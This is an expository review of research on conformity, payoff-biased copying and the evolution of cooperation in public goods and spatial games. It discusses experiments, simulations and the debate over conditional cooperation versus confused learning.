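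The paper's most disputed result is about competition between groups. Cooperators lose to defectors within a group, but groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors. If people sometimes imitate members of more successful groups, cooperation might spread between groups faster than it disappears within them. Anthropologists call this cultural group selection. Several had argued that conformity helps this process by making each group uniform, which preserves the differences between groups.

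To test this, Molleman and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated individuals into between 10 and 200 groups and started with a single cooperator. Nearly all learning took place within groups, but individuals occasionally compared payoffs with a member of another group. Cooperation took over more often as γ increased, but this alone does not confirm the argument, because a higher γ also means less payoff-based learning, which destroys cooperation within groups. The researchers therefore reran the model with random copying in place of conformist copying. Cooperation spread more easily than it had with conformity, for every group size and every value of γ they examined.

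When a cooperator appears in a group of defectors, both payoffs and conformity to the majority lead it to defect. Conformity also protects cooperative groups against a newly arrived defector, but in this model this protection was not enough to offset that effect.

That conclusion depends on cooperators having to enter other groups one at a time. Molleman and colleagues cite another simulation in which whole groups could replace other groups and conformity could help. They also leave out benefits such as the trust that may develop among people who share habits. Their agents all use the same mixture of learning rules, whereas people in experiments differ in how much they copy what is common and how much they copy what is successful. A few payoff-based learners in a population of conformists could keep both roads in use by moving to whichever was emptier.

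### Conformity brought in from elsewhere

It would be odd for social dilemmas to have produced conformity if it does so little to start cooperation. Kido and Takezawa simulated the evolution of conformity to find out whether they could have. Their agents live in groups of 16 and face 40 rounds of a social dilemma, in which they can contribute and can give up some of their payoff to punish those who don't. Each agent weighs its own payoff, what the rest of its group did in the previous round, and an injunctive norm in favour of contributing, punishing or both. The weights on the last two are inherited. After the 40 rounds, groups with more cooperation are more likely to reproduce, and within the resulting groups, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to have offspring. Half of each group then moves elsewhere.

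When conformity started close to zero, it was still very low after 30,000 generations. The researchers then assumed that people had already acquired some conformity in other parts of life, where it was useful, and carried it over. Biologists call this exaptation. The standard example is feathers, which first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Under this assumption, the average weight on conformity started at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

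Cooperation then evolved under a much wider range of conditions. Even when the injunctive norm encouraged neither contributing nor punishing, about 60% of agents cooperated. The simulated societies fell into two types. In one, the average weight on conformity was 0.43 and only about 10% of agents punished. In the other, the weight had fallen to 0.14 and 48% punished. Cooperation was usually higher in the second type.

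Societies that relied on conformity were also less secure. When Kido and Takezawa had cooperative groups from their simulations play another 40 rounds, cooperation based on conformity was unstable. The rule above suggests why. With a threshold of two thirds, a group in which 70% cooperate will become more cooperative, but if a few members defect and the share drops to 65%, it will keep falling. Punishment, by contrast, makes defecting less profitable even for agents who don't care what others do.

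Many of the simulated societies changed from one type to the other. In one run that Kido and Takezawa describe in detail, cooperation depended on conformity for about the first 300 generations. Cooperation then fell to around 50%, until punishment spread and it recovered. By about the 2,500th generation, conformity had almost disappeared. They suggest that conformity had kept some groups cooperative long enough for a willingness to punish to evolve in them.

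These results look more favourable to conformity than those of Molleman and colleagues, probably in part because of how groups compete. Kido and Takezawa let whole groups reproduce, so a cooperator doesn't have to convert a group of defectors alone. Their result also depends on each new generation starting with random behaviour, which gives every group a chance of beginning with many cooperators. When the researchers let offspring inherit their parents' behaviour instead, conformity became an obstacle, and cooperation could not emerge once defection was established. The injunctive norm in the model also never favours selfishness and never changes, whereas in real groups, what people approve of may depend on what is common.

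### When common behaviour starts to look right

Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested this in nine experiments, reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. According to a Karolinska Institutet press release, *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants watched other people play a public goods game. After every round, they judged whether the players' choices were morally right and whether the players should lose money for them. The researchers varied how many players were generous and how many selfish.

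Participants judged both generosity and selfishness more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. They still considered generosity more moral than selfishness throughout, so they were not judging by frequency alone. They also reached their judgements faster when a behaviour was common. The number of selfish players affected how willing participants were to spend their own money on punishing selfishness.

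The effect on punishment matters most for cooperation. In the earlier example, it took fines from three contributors to deter a free rider. If one of the three becomes more tolerant because free riding has become more common, free riding is profitable again. More people will then free ride, which makes the rest more tolerant still. Lindstrom and colleagues simulated populations whose members judge behaviour by how common it is, and found that moral norms stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly.

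In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) measured separately several judgements that might have shifted together. Their six studies, with 2,671 participants, described everyday situations such as someone talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch. In the five main studies, participants first rated each behaviour on scales from 0 to 100, then answered some trivia questions as a distraction. They then reread the descriptions, were told that either 20% or 80% of the people in the situation were doing the same thing, and rated the behaviour again. The table shows how far the ratings of bad behaviour moved, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

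| Participants' rating of | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| how far others approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| how moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| how moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| how likely they are to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common greatly changed what participants thought about other people's views but hardly changed their own moral views. Their intentions changed slightly, but this doesn't measure how people behave, because participants were only imagining the situations. Participants came from an online work platform, so the results may not hold in other populations.

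How common a behaviour was affected most of the ratings more strongly for conventions and matters of fairness than for harming someone. Free riding in a public goods game is probably closer to cheating on a test than to stealing a colleague's lunch, so people may well take their standards for cooperation from the majority.

The near-zero effect on participants' own moral judgements seems to conflict with the findings of Lindstrom and colleagues and with a series of experiments by Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, in which information about frequency influenced what participants themselves considered moral. The results may differ because participants' prior opinions were firmer in some studies than in others. Most adults have settled views about stealing lunches but not about how much a stranger should invest in a laboratory game. Endress and Ahmed's results with imaginary cities fit this explanation.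 Seeing ten people rather than one do something made participants more likely to think that the locals found it acceptable, whether the behaviour was good, bad or neutral. Participants' own acceptance clearly rose only for neutral behaviour.

In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries. Respondents rated how common and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it easier to justify, and individual respondents tended to be more lenient towards the behaviours they thought were most common. Both associations were somewhat stronger among less religious people. The researchers had expected this difference, reasoning that religious people can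 take their moral judgements from religious authorities.

A survey can't show which of the two ratings influences the other. Someone who cheats on taxes has a reason to believe both that everybody does it and that it isn't wrong. *Who Doesn't?* (2015) studied this problem with a game in which players could act corruptly. Players who believed corruption was more common played more corruptly. In one study, the researchers asked about these beliefs only after the game, when players may have been making excuses. In another, they asked beforehand and still found the link, so excuses after the fact can't be the whole explanation.

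Children, too, sometimes treat common behaviour as required. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) describes research in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said this was not allowed, although nobody had told them of a rule.

### From common to approved

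Andreas Olsson, who led the Karolinska experiments, calls it "flawed logic" to infer that a behaviour is right because it is common, since this confuses facts with moral values. Inferring that a group approves of a behaviour because it is common is different, because approval is also a fact about the group, and how people behave can be evidence of it. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports how 25,422 people in 90 societies judged 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. The combinations that people considered more common were usually also those they considered more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. People may judge a behaviour appropriate because it is common, or it may be common because they find it appropriate. To the extent that the second is true, an observer can usually infer correctly what a group approves of from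 what its members do.

The guess is less reliable when people have other reasons to behave as they do. For example, an observer might start out thinking that a group is as likely as not to approve of a behaviour. Contributing leaves a person worse off, so it seldom becomes common without approval. If it is common in 60% of groups that approve of it and in 5% of those that don't, seeing most people contribute raises the probability that the group approves from 50% to 92%. Free riding is profitable, so it can become common whether people approve or not. If it is common in 90% of groups that approve of it and in 60% of those that don't, seeing most people free ride raises the probability of approval only from 50% to 60%. These percentages are invented, but a common sacrifice should generally be much stronger evidence than a common indulgence that a group approves of the behaviour or demands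 it. Even so, a common sacrifice may be useless, like the ceremony in which everyone burns 12 units.

Common behaviour is also better evidence of approval when people act in public, know what they are doing and could easily do something else. A crowded motorway, for example, doesn't show that drivers approve of traffic jams. Littering is weak evidence for a different reason, which is that each person does it to save a little effort. The dirty floor in the garage Cialdini and colleagues studied therefore gave drivers little reason to think that others wouldn't mind if they littered.

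People can also be wrong about one another in a way that sustains itself. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a practice but believe that most of the others accept it. *Behavioral contagion on social media* mentions it as a case in which people can badly misjudge how common something is, though the mistake is more often about what others think.

Suppose ten colleagues share a kitchen, and eight of them dislike the mess and would clean up if they thought the others cared. Each of the eight sees dirty dishes every day, concludes that the others don't mind, and leaves a plate in the sink to avoid being the only one who cleans. The other seven see that plate and take it as more evidence that nobody else minds.

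Deutchman and colleagues found that participants took a common behaviour as a sign that other people approved of it, while their own moral views stayed almost the same. If everyone in a group reasons like this, they will all overestimate how much the others approve. The researchers call it a paradox that people think others' moral judgements are easily swayed when their own mostly are not.

Conformist copying makes such a mistake harder to correct. A newcomer who follows the majority also leaves dirty plates, and the next newcomer sees eleven people doing so instead of ten. Neither newcomer can learn from counting plates that eight of the original ten would rather have a clean kitchen.

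## Copying whoever earns most

If most farmers in a valley plant one kind of maize and a few plant another that yields twice as much, a newcomer should copy the few, though a conformist would copy the majority. In success-based copying, which many papers call payoff-biased learning, agents choose what to copy based on others' payoffs. This can spread a good practice from a few people to a whole population, which conformity would prevent. In a social dilemma, it can spread free riding in the same way.

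### How free riding spreads

Suppose that after each round of a game, everyone in a large population looks at one other person, chosen at random. If that person behaved differently and earned more, the observer switches to that behaviour with a probability of *k* times the difference in earnings. Otherwise, the observer keeps their current behaviour. With *k* = 0.01, a difference of 12 units gives a 12% chance of switching.

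If a share *p* of the population cooperates, p(1 − p) of all observers are cooperators looking at a defector, and just as many are defectors looking at a cooperator. When defectors earn more, a fraction k(π_D − π_C) of those cooperators switch and no defector does, where π_D and π_C are the payoffs of defectors and cooperators. When cooperators earn more, the opposite happens. In both cases, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

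dp/dt = k·p(1 − p)(π_C − π_D).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, with offspring in place of imitators. Payoffs also vary among cooperators and among defectors, so a defector sometimes meets a cooperator who earned more, and may start cooperating. Because the probability of switching is proportional to the difference in payoff, switches in both directions combine to give the same equation, with π_C and π_D as average payoffs.

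In the running example, four players receive 20 units each, and every contribution of 20 returns 8 units to each of them. If groups form at random, a player has 3*p* contributing groupmates on average, who bring it 24*p* units. A contributor also gets 8 units back from its own contribution, while a free rider keeps its 20. Their average payoffs are therefore

π_C = 8 + 24p and π_D = 20 + 24p.

A free rider earns 12 units more than a contributor at every value of *p*, so dp/dt = −12k·p(1 − p). This is negative whenever the population contains both contributors and free riders.

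Agents that compare themselves only with their own groupmates see the larger gap of 20 units, because a free rider in the same group also receives 8 units from the contributor's money, while a free rider in another group does not. For these agents, dp/dt = −20k·p(1 − p), so free riding spreads faster.

The table shows what happens to a population that starts with 90% contributors, with *k* = 0.01:

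| Share contributing | Contributors earn | Free riders earn | Population average | Rounds, comparing with strangers | Rounds, comparing with groupmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.6 | 41.6 | 30.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 18 | 11 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 37 | 22 |

By the last row, free riders earn 22.4 units, less than the 29.6 that contributors earned at the start. Each agent that switched to free riding earned 12 units more than it would have by contributing, so none misjudged its own interest. But each switch also takes 8 units from each of three groupmates. When all four members of a group switch, each gains 12 units from its own switch and loses 24 from the others' switches. Its income therefore falls from 32 units, when everyone contributes, to 20, when nobody does.

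Some imitators always copy the highest earner in their group. In a mixed group that is always a free rider, so in a group of four, one free rider converts the other three members at once. Only groups made up entirely of contributors stay cooperative. If groups form at random and a share *p* of the population contributes, the share after one round is *p*⁴. If new groups form each round, a population that starts with 90% contributors drops to 66%, then 19%, then 0.1%.

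Conformity can hold this process back if enough agents cooperate. The payoff gap determines the disadvantage *s* in the earlier formula that combined conformity with payoffs. Here *s* is 12*k* if agents compare themselves with strangers and 20*k* if they compare themselves with groupmates. With *k* = 0.01 and conformity of strength 0.3, cooperation grows once its share exceeds 70% in the first case and 83% in the second.

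### What a payoff leaves out

Success-based copying works well for the farmers because one farmer's choice of maize doesn't affect another's harvest. If one variety yields *a* and the other *b*, and a share *p* of farmers plants the first, the average harvest changes at the rate

k·p(1 − p)(a − b)².

A square can't be negative, so copying always raises the average until everyone plants the better variety. Agents in the public goods game follow the same rule, but the population average there is 20 + 12*p* and copying lowers *p*, so the average falls at a rate of 144*k*·*p*(1 − *p*).

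An agent's payoff does not include the effect of its choice on others. A free rider in a group with three contributors earns 44 units, but the other three earn 24 units less in total than if it had contributed. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality. An observer sees only the free rider's visible fitness, the part of its success that others can observe, which is usually its own recent payoff. The 24-unit loss lowers the contributors' payoffs, which makes contributing look even worse.

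If observers subtracted those 24 units from every free rider's earnings, the free rider in this group would score 20 and each contributor 24. Across random groups, contributors would be 12 units ahead on average, and the same copying rule would spread contributing. But to make this correction, an observer has to know how much everyone else would have earned if the demonstrator had acted differently, which people can rarely observe.

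Payoffs also depend partly on luck. Under the rule above, chance differences cancel out over many comparisons, but a person who makes only one may well copy somebody who was just lucky. In a social dilemma this can even help cooperation a little, because luck sometimes makes a cooperator look successful.

### Sorting people by what they look at

*Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015) tested how success-based copying affects cooperation among people. The researchers first observed which information people looked up, then grouped people with the same habit together.

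In the first part, 200 participants, mostly students, played four games in groups of five at a laboratory in Groningen. The games were a social dilemma, a coordination game, an evasion game, and a game in which nobody's payoff depended on anyone else. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the instructions presented it as a farmer's choice between two crops. Before each choice, participants could pay 2 points for up to four pieces of information. Each piece was either one group member's choice in the previous round or the amount one member had earned.

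In nearly 87% of requests, participants asked either for the choices of all four groupmates, which show how common each option is, or for the choices and earnings of two groupmates, which give some idea of how well each option pays. Of the 145 people who requested information in all three social games, 69 mostly asked about frequency in every game and 23 mostly asked about success. The other 53 changed their focus between games.

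A month later, 160 of the participants came back. The researchers sorted them into 32 groups of five. Half the groups contained only frequency-based learners and a quarter only success-based learners. The remaining 8 groups were mixed, and most of their members had been less consistent. The games had the same structure as before, but participants now chose between two companies to invest in, and all the amounts were multiplied by 1.5.

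In the first part of van den Berg and colleagues' social dilemma, a defector earned 60*p* points on average, where *p* is the share of the group that cooperated, and a cooperator in the same group earned 20 less, as in the running example. Each player therefore averaged 40 points if all five cooperated and zero if all five defected. A cooperator who switched to defecting would gain only 8 points on average, because switching lowered *p* by 0.2. The computer also added a random amount to each payoff, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a cooperator would have earned more than a defector in the same group about a quarter of the time.

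In the first round, before anyone had information about the others, 36.2% of frequency-based learners and 35.0% of success-based learners cooperated. Over all 20 rounds, groups of frequency-based learners cooperated significantly more than groups of success-based learners and earned more as a result. Mixed groups fell in between.

To explain this, van den Berg and colleagues looked at how people responded to each kind of information. Those who saw others earn much more with the opposite behaviour tended to switch to it, whether they had been cooperating or defecting. If the difference in earnings was small, they usually stuck with what they were doing. This is close to the copying rule in the replicator equation, with some inertia added.

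People who had cooperated were more likely to continue if they saw many groupmates cooperate. But those who had defected went back to cooperating about 35% of the time, whether none or all four of their groupmates had cooperated. A textbook conformist would have followed their groupmates in both situations, and groups of conformists would have drifted towards uniform cooperation or uniform defection. The groups in the experiment kept cooperating at an intermediate level.

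These groups were probably lucky that their members were not textbook conformists. Only 36% cooperated at the start, so conformity would have reduced cooperation further. Cooperation held up partly because defectors kept switching back to it. Among participants who had defected and then requested no information, only 16% cooperated in the next round. Looking at others' choices was associated with more cooperation, even though what defectors saw had no effect on them.

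In a simulation, simplified versions of the two responses were enough to reproduce the difference between the groups. Other causes are still possible, because participants in the experiment chose what to look at. People who look up what others earn may be more competitive, for example, and this might not show in the first round. A stronger test is for the researchers to decide what participants can see.

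### When people can see both

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) did this in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, using a public goods game in which each participant could contribute up to 20 units. In one condition, 288 participants learned nothing about other players between rounds. In others, participants saw various kinds of information about what other people did and how successful they were.

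Information about others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Contributions were lowest when participants could see how successful players behaved. In every condition with information, the median contribution fell below 3 units by the final round, and in five of the eight conditions designed to study social learning it reached zero. Each of those eight conditions had only 24 participants, so comparisons between individual conditions call for some caution, but the overall pattern is clear. The researchers attribute the decline to participants preferring to copy successful players, who contributed less, over copying common behaviour.

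In *A preference to learn from successful rather than common behaviours*, Burton-Chellew and D'Amico (2021) compared how keen 489 participants were to learn about common and successful behaviour, and how likely they were to copy each. The examples came from players in an earlier experiment, so participants could not be copying to reward or punish their own groupmates. Participants were mostly interested in successful behaviour, and seeing it led them to contribute less, even when they could also see a stable and fairly high level of cooperation.

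In Groningen, by contrast, people who consistently looked at frequency outnumbered those who consistently looked at success by three to one. Price may partly explain the difference. Participants could buy either the choices of four groupmates or the choices and earnings of two, and the earnings contained a lot of random noise, so information about success was poor value. In an ordinary public goods game, payoffs contain no noise, so comparing a free rider with a contributor from the same group shows exactly who did better.

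What people copy also varies between countries. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* reports that Chinese participants tended to adopt behaviour that earned others more, while British participants tended to cooperate only if enough of their peers did. This contradicts the common view that Chinese people are more inclined to follow the majority. A copying rule that works in a laboratory in one country may therefore be a poor guide to how cooperation would fare in another.

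How much copying matters is also uncertain. In the online experiment in *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, participants' contributions fitted success-based copying better than conformity or copying prestigious people. But the effect was small, and the researchers' simulation suggested that participants' general willingness to cooperate explained more of their behaviour than copying did.

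### Why contributions fall

Contributions to public goods games also decline when players can't see what anyone else earns. Fehr and Gächter's participants learned only their group's total contribution, and most of them still ended up contributing nothing. Copying high earners can't explain that decline, and researchers have debated its cause for decades.

According to one explanation, most players are conditional cooperators, willing to contribute if others do, who start out optimistic and become disappointed. Suppose three members of a group contribute 12 units each in the first round and a fourth contributes nothing, so the average is 9. If the three contribute 9 each in the next round, the average falls to 6.75. If they keep matching the previous round's average, they contribute less than 1 unit each by the tenth round. The fourth player's selfishness is enough to make the other three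 cut their contributions, although none of them ever comes to prefer free riding.

The rival explanation is that many players don't understand the game at first. They want to earn as much as possible, but they contribute because they wrongly believe it will help them do so, or just to see what happens. As they play, they notice that they earn more when they keep their money. Psychologists and economists call these players confused learners.

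Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found a way to test the second explanation. Learning from one's own payoffs is easy only if one's own choice has a noticeable effect on them. A player who contributes everything may still earn more than in the previous round because its groupmates happened to be generous, and may draw the wrong lesson. If each unit contributed returns *m* units to every player in a group of *N*, with *m* less than 1, the share of a player's possible range of payoffs that depends on its own choice is

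i = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

The researchers call this the player's influence. In the running example, a player's own choice changes its payoff by 12 units, and the other three players' choices can change it by up to 24, so its influence is 12 out of 36, or one third. With twelve players instead of four, it would be 12%. If players learn from their payoffs, contributions should fall faster where influence is greater, that is, in smaller groups and in games with lower returns.

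Burton-Chellew and West first checked whether people learn in this way when they have no social motives. They told 216 participants that they could put coins into a "black box", which would return some number of coins according to a partly random formula. In fact, the participants were playing a public goods game with one another. At most five suspected anything social, while more than half thought the study was about risk, gambling or investment.

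In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43%, the average input fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In the two other versions, with larger groups or a higher return, influence was 11% or 12%, and participants were still putting in just over half of their coins at the end. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) reports later experiments that found some learning even in groups of twelve and with high returns. Participants also learned when their groupmates were computers that played at random.

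The main analysis covered 237 public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. On average, players began by contributing 49% of their money, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games that gave players more influence over their own payoffs. None of the models the researchers tried of fair-minded or altruistic players, including some who were more patient when contributing did more good, predicted the rates of decline nearly as well.

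When a game showed players what each groupmate had contributed and earned, contributions generally fell faster, and influence mattered less. Within a group, those who contribute less always earn more (the 20-unit gap again), so players who can compare groupmates don't need to work out the effect of their own choice from confusing experience. The faster fall also suggests that many players had not understood the game, since anyone who had could already tell who earned most by seeing who contributed least.

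The same analysis included ten games in which contributing was best for both the individual and the group. Players started by contributing only about two thirds of their money on average, and their contributions rose more readily where they had more influence. Altruists who understood these games would have contributed everything from the start.

The comparison is limited because it uses averages from published studies, not individual players' choices, and because researchers did not randomly assign participants to different kinds of game. The altruistic models also assume that the proportion of conditional cooperators is the same in every kind of game.

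### Separating earnings from contributions

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) ran a more direct test, described in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played exactly the game in the running example, with four players, 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. Groups stayed together for nine rounds. The researchers varied what players saw after each round, and never showed them what their groupmates earned:

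| What players saw | Groups | Change in contributions per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about −1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Their own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 | 65% |

Players who saw only their groupmates' contributions had enough information to become disappointed in them, yet they reduced their own contributions much more slowly than players who saw only their earnings. The most informative comparison is between the second row and the last. Displaying earnings as well made contributions fall faster, even though a player who understands the game can work out its own earnings from what everyone contributed.

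The experiment provides less decisive evidence about the effect of disappointment. The decline was not significantly faster when participants saw their groupmates' contributions than when they saw nothing, but only 21 groups saw nothing. The estimate is compatible with an extra decline of more than 2 percentage points per round, which would be substantial.

Before the main game, each participant also played one round with three computers that contributed at random. Participants knew that contributing could not help anyone, but 82% contributed something, with an average of 8.2 units. After the main game, only a quarter knew that a player's most profitable choice in a single round doesn't depend on what others contribute. Asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and another 6% said they had wanted to make more than the others. The remaining 40%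 said they had wanted to avoid inequality or help the group, so even here a large minority claimed to care about other people.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that some players mistake the game for something like a stag hunt, where a selfish player does best to cooperate if enough others do. Such players would match their groupmates' contributions without caring about fairness. They would be hard to distinguish from conditional cooperators by their behaviour alone.

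### The case for conditional cooperation

Defenders of conditional cooperation rely heavily on experiments in which players state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. Many say they would contribute more if the others did. Because they answer before playing, they can't have learned this from the game. But the experiment with computers shows that people may also contribute when there is nobody to be fair to.

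In repeated games, a researcher could also easily mistake regression to the mean for a wish to match other players. People who make an unusually low choice are likely to make a higher one next time. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that participants who had contributed less than their groupmates tended to raise their contributions in the next round, even though they had received no information about those groupmates.

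The learning explanation has problems of its own. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared an ordinary public goods game with a version in which players had very limited information. It concluded that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and that confusion need not make people look more cooperative than they are. In at least one experiment, telling people which choice earns them most and which earns the group most did not significantly change contributions. It should have reduced them if confusion were the main reason for contributing.

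In 2024, defenders of social preferences reported two experiments in which participants could play only after correctly answering every question in a quiz about the game's incentives. Only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood the game. The researchers concluded that people contribute in groups of humans because of social preferences, and suggested that they contribute to computers mainly because they are used to following social norms. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) disputed the conclusion in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. One reason to doubt it is that a compulsory quiz may teach people how the game works. If so, the experiments can show how people behave once they understand the game, but they provide little evidence of how many understood it in earlier experiments with an easier quiz or none.

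Both explanations can be partly right. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) claims in its full title that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline of cooperation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin report that it found people's apparent preference for matching others weakens as they gain experience. A player could start out willing to match its groupmates, lower its contributions when they lower theirs, and care less about matching them as it learns what free riding earns.

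For an agent deciding what to copy, the effect of seeing payoffs matters more than what first made people generous, and the evidence for that effect is stronger. The effect appears in the Groningen groups, the experiments that let people copy successful players, the comparison of 237 games and Lausanne. *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) reports a similar effect in a competitive game. Participants who could see their own payoffs behaved less cooperatively in the long run, because they were less likely to switch to rules of thumb that favour cooperation.

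The disagreement about motives matters to anyone who wants to keep contributions up. If players are disappointed conditional cooperators, it should help to convince them that others will contribute. If they are learning what earns them most, the effect of such reassurance will wear off as they gain experience. Burton-Chellew and West therefore recommend incentives that make cooperation worthwhile for the individual. In the running example, a fine of more than 12 units for free riding would make contributing the better choice. The fine would have to exceed 20 units for contributors to earn more than free riders in the same group, so that people who copy their most successful groupmate would contribute as well.

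## Comparing neighbours and groups instead of individuals

In the running example, a free rider earns 20 units more than a contributor in the same mixed group. Comparing groups can reverse this order. Each member of a group where everyone contributes earns 32 units, while each member of a group of free riders earns 20, so an agent that copies someone from the richer group will contribute.

The agent has to copy the richer group, not the richest person. A free rider with three contributing groupmates earns 44 units, more than anyone in a group where all four contribute, so an agent that copies the highest earner across all groups will copy that free rider.

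Copying successful individuals can still spread contributing if contributors mostly share groups with one another. Suppose each of a contributor's groupmates contributes with probability p_C, and each of a free rider's with probability p_D. On average, a contributor then earns 8 + 24p_C and a free rider 20 + 24p_D, so contributors earn more when

p_C − p_D > 1/2.

When groups form at random, the difference is zero and free riders are 12 units ahead, as before. When every group is uniform, the difference is 1 and contributors are 12 units ahead. If 80% of a contributor's groupmates contribute, contributors do better as long as fewer than 30% of a free rider's groupmates do. Biologists call this tendency of similar individuals to group together assortment. Copying can produce it on its own if agents copy the same neighbours they play with.

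### Clusters on a grid

In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May describe agents that fill the squares of a large grid and play a two-person game with their neighbours. In a simple version with eight neighbours, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns *T*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns nothing. After each round, every agent adopts the behaviour of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours.

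Suppose *T* is 1.45 and nine cooperators form a square block among defectors. The cooperator in the middle has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. Those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. A defector next to the block touches at most three cooperators, so it earns at most 4.35. Every defector that touches the block can see a cooperator who earned more than any defector in view, so they all switch to cooperating and the block grows from 9 agents to 25.

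A lone defector among cooperators at first earns 11.6 while its eight neighbours earn 7 each, so all eight copy it. The original defector then has only defectors around it and earns nothing. The most successful defectors, at the corners of the new block, earn 7.25. Every cooperator next to the block has a cooperating neighbour one step further out who earns 8, so defection stops spreading.

In a separate group of four, where agents copied the highest earner, as soon as one agent was a free rider, the others became free riders too. The same rule protects cooperation on the grid because neighbourhoods overlap, so a cooperator at the edge of a block sees both the defector who exploits it and a better-off cooperator on its other side.

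Bravo found that cooperation spread more often when simulated agents copied their single most successful neighbour than when they copied the majority or the behaviour with the best average payoff nearby. Each of the 1,024 agents could give up some of its own payoff to help its eight neighbours, and those that earned less than their neighbours' average looked for a behaviour to copy. When they copied the highest earner, cooperation first shrank to a few small clusters, then often spread until only a few clusters of defectors remained. Cooperators earned less than defectors on average, but the highest earners were cooperators. Under the other two rules, cooperation mostly failed to spread. Cooperation usually did much better under all three rules if low earners could also move to an empty square.

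### Less reliable copying

People can't always tell which of their neighbours earns most. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) therefore compares Nowak and May's rule with the rule behind the replicator equation, in which an agent compares itself with one random neighbour. Under the second rule, the grid helps cooperation much less.

In one of their examples, *T* is only 1.1, but a cooperator loses 0.7 whenever it meets a defector. Along a straight border between the two types, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 − 2.1 = 2.9. The defectors opposite earn 3.3, and cooperators away from the border earn 8. If everyone copies the best neighbour, the border doesn't move, because cooperators there can see someone earning 8 and defectors can see nobody earning more than 3.3. If everyone looks at a random neighbour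 instead, a cooperator at the border has a 3 in 8 chance of seeing a defector and may switch because the defector earned more, while the defectors opposite have no higher-earning neighbour to copy.

The researchers simulated this game with 10,000 agents, half of whom cooperated at the start. Either rule alone led to general defection. When agents mixed the two rules, almost all of them ended up cooperating, across a wide range of proportions. Looking at random neighbours makes the border between cooperators and defectors uneven. Next to a bulge, a cooperator can have six cooperating neighbours and earn 4.6, while the defector beside it has four and earns 4.4. Defectors who then copy their best neighbour switch to cooperation one after another, and the cooperating area grows.

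Copying can also mislead an agent whose surroundings differ from the demonstrator's. Szolnoki, Xie and colleagues (2011), in *Imitating emotions instead of strategies in spatial games elevates social welfare*, point out that defecting works well for someone who lives among cooperators, but an agent with defecting neighbours gains little by copying it. When their simulated agents, placed on a grid, copied behaviour and occasionally chose a less successful neighbour by mistake, defectors took over in most social dilemmas. The researchers then let agents copy a neighbour's willingness to cooperate with those who earned less than it did and its willingness to cooperate with those who earned more. This produced more cooperation, as long as cooperators did not lose too much when they met defectors.

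### Ignoring one's own payoff

An agent can compare its neighbours with itself or only with one another, and this affects cooperation too. Suppose *N* agents each have *d* neighbours, and cooperating means paying *c* for each neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit of *b*. Now and then an agent drops its own behaviour and copies one of its neighbours, favouring the more successful ones slightly. Cooperation then has the advantage if

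b/c > d(N − 2)/(N − 2d).

Cooperation has the advantage when a lone cooperator is more likely to convert a population of defectors than a lone defector is to convert a population of cooperators. In a very large network, the threshold is *d*, so with six neighbours the benefit must be more than six times the cost. The threshold is the same whether the agent considers two of its neighbours or all of them. If the agent also considers its own payoff, with the same weight as each neighbour's, the threshold in a large network rises to *d* + 2. If it compares itself with just one random neighbour, cooperation never has the advantage, however large the benefit.

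An agent that compares its payoff with a neighbour's is comparing itself with someone it has just helped or exploited. If it cooperated, it gave up *c* to raise the payoff it now measures itself against. When an agent instead compares its neighbours with each other, those neighbours often don't play together, so a cooperator among them usually hasn't raised the payoff of the one it is compared with. The cooperator is also more likely than a defector to have cooperators around it.

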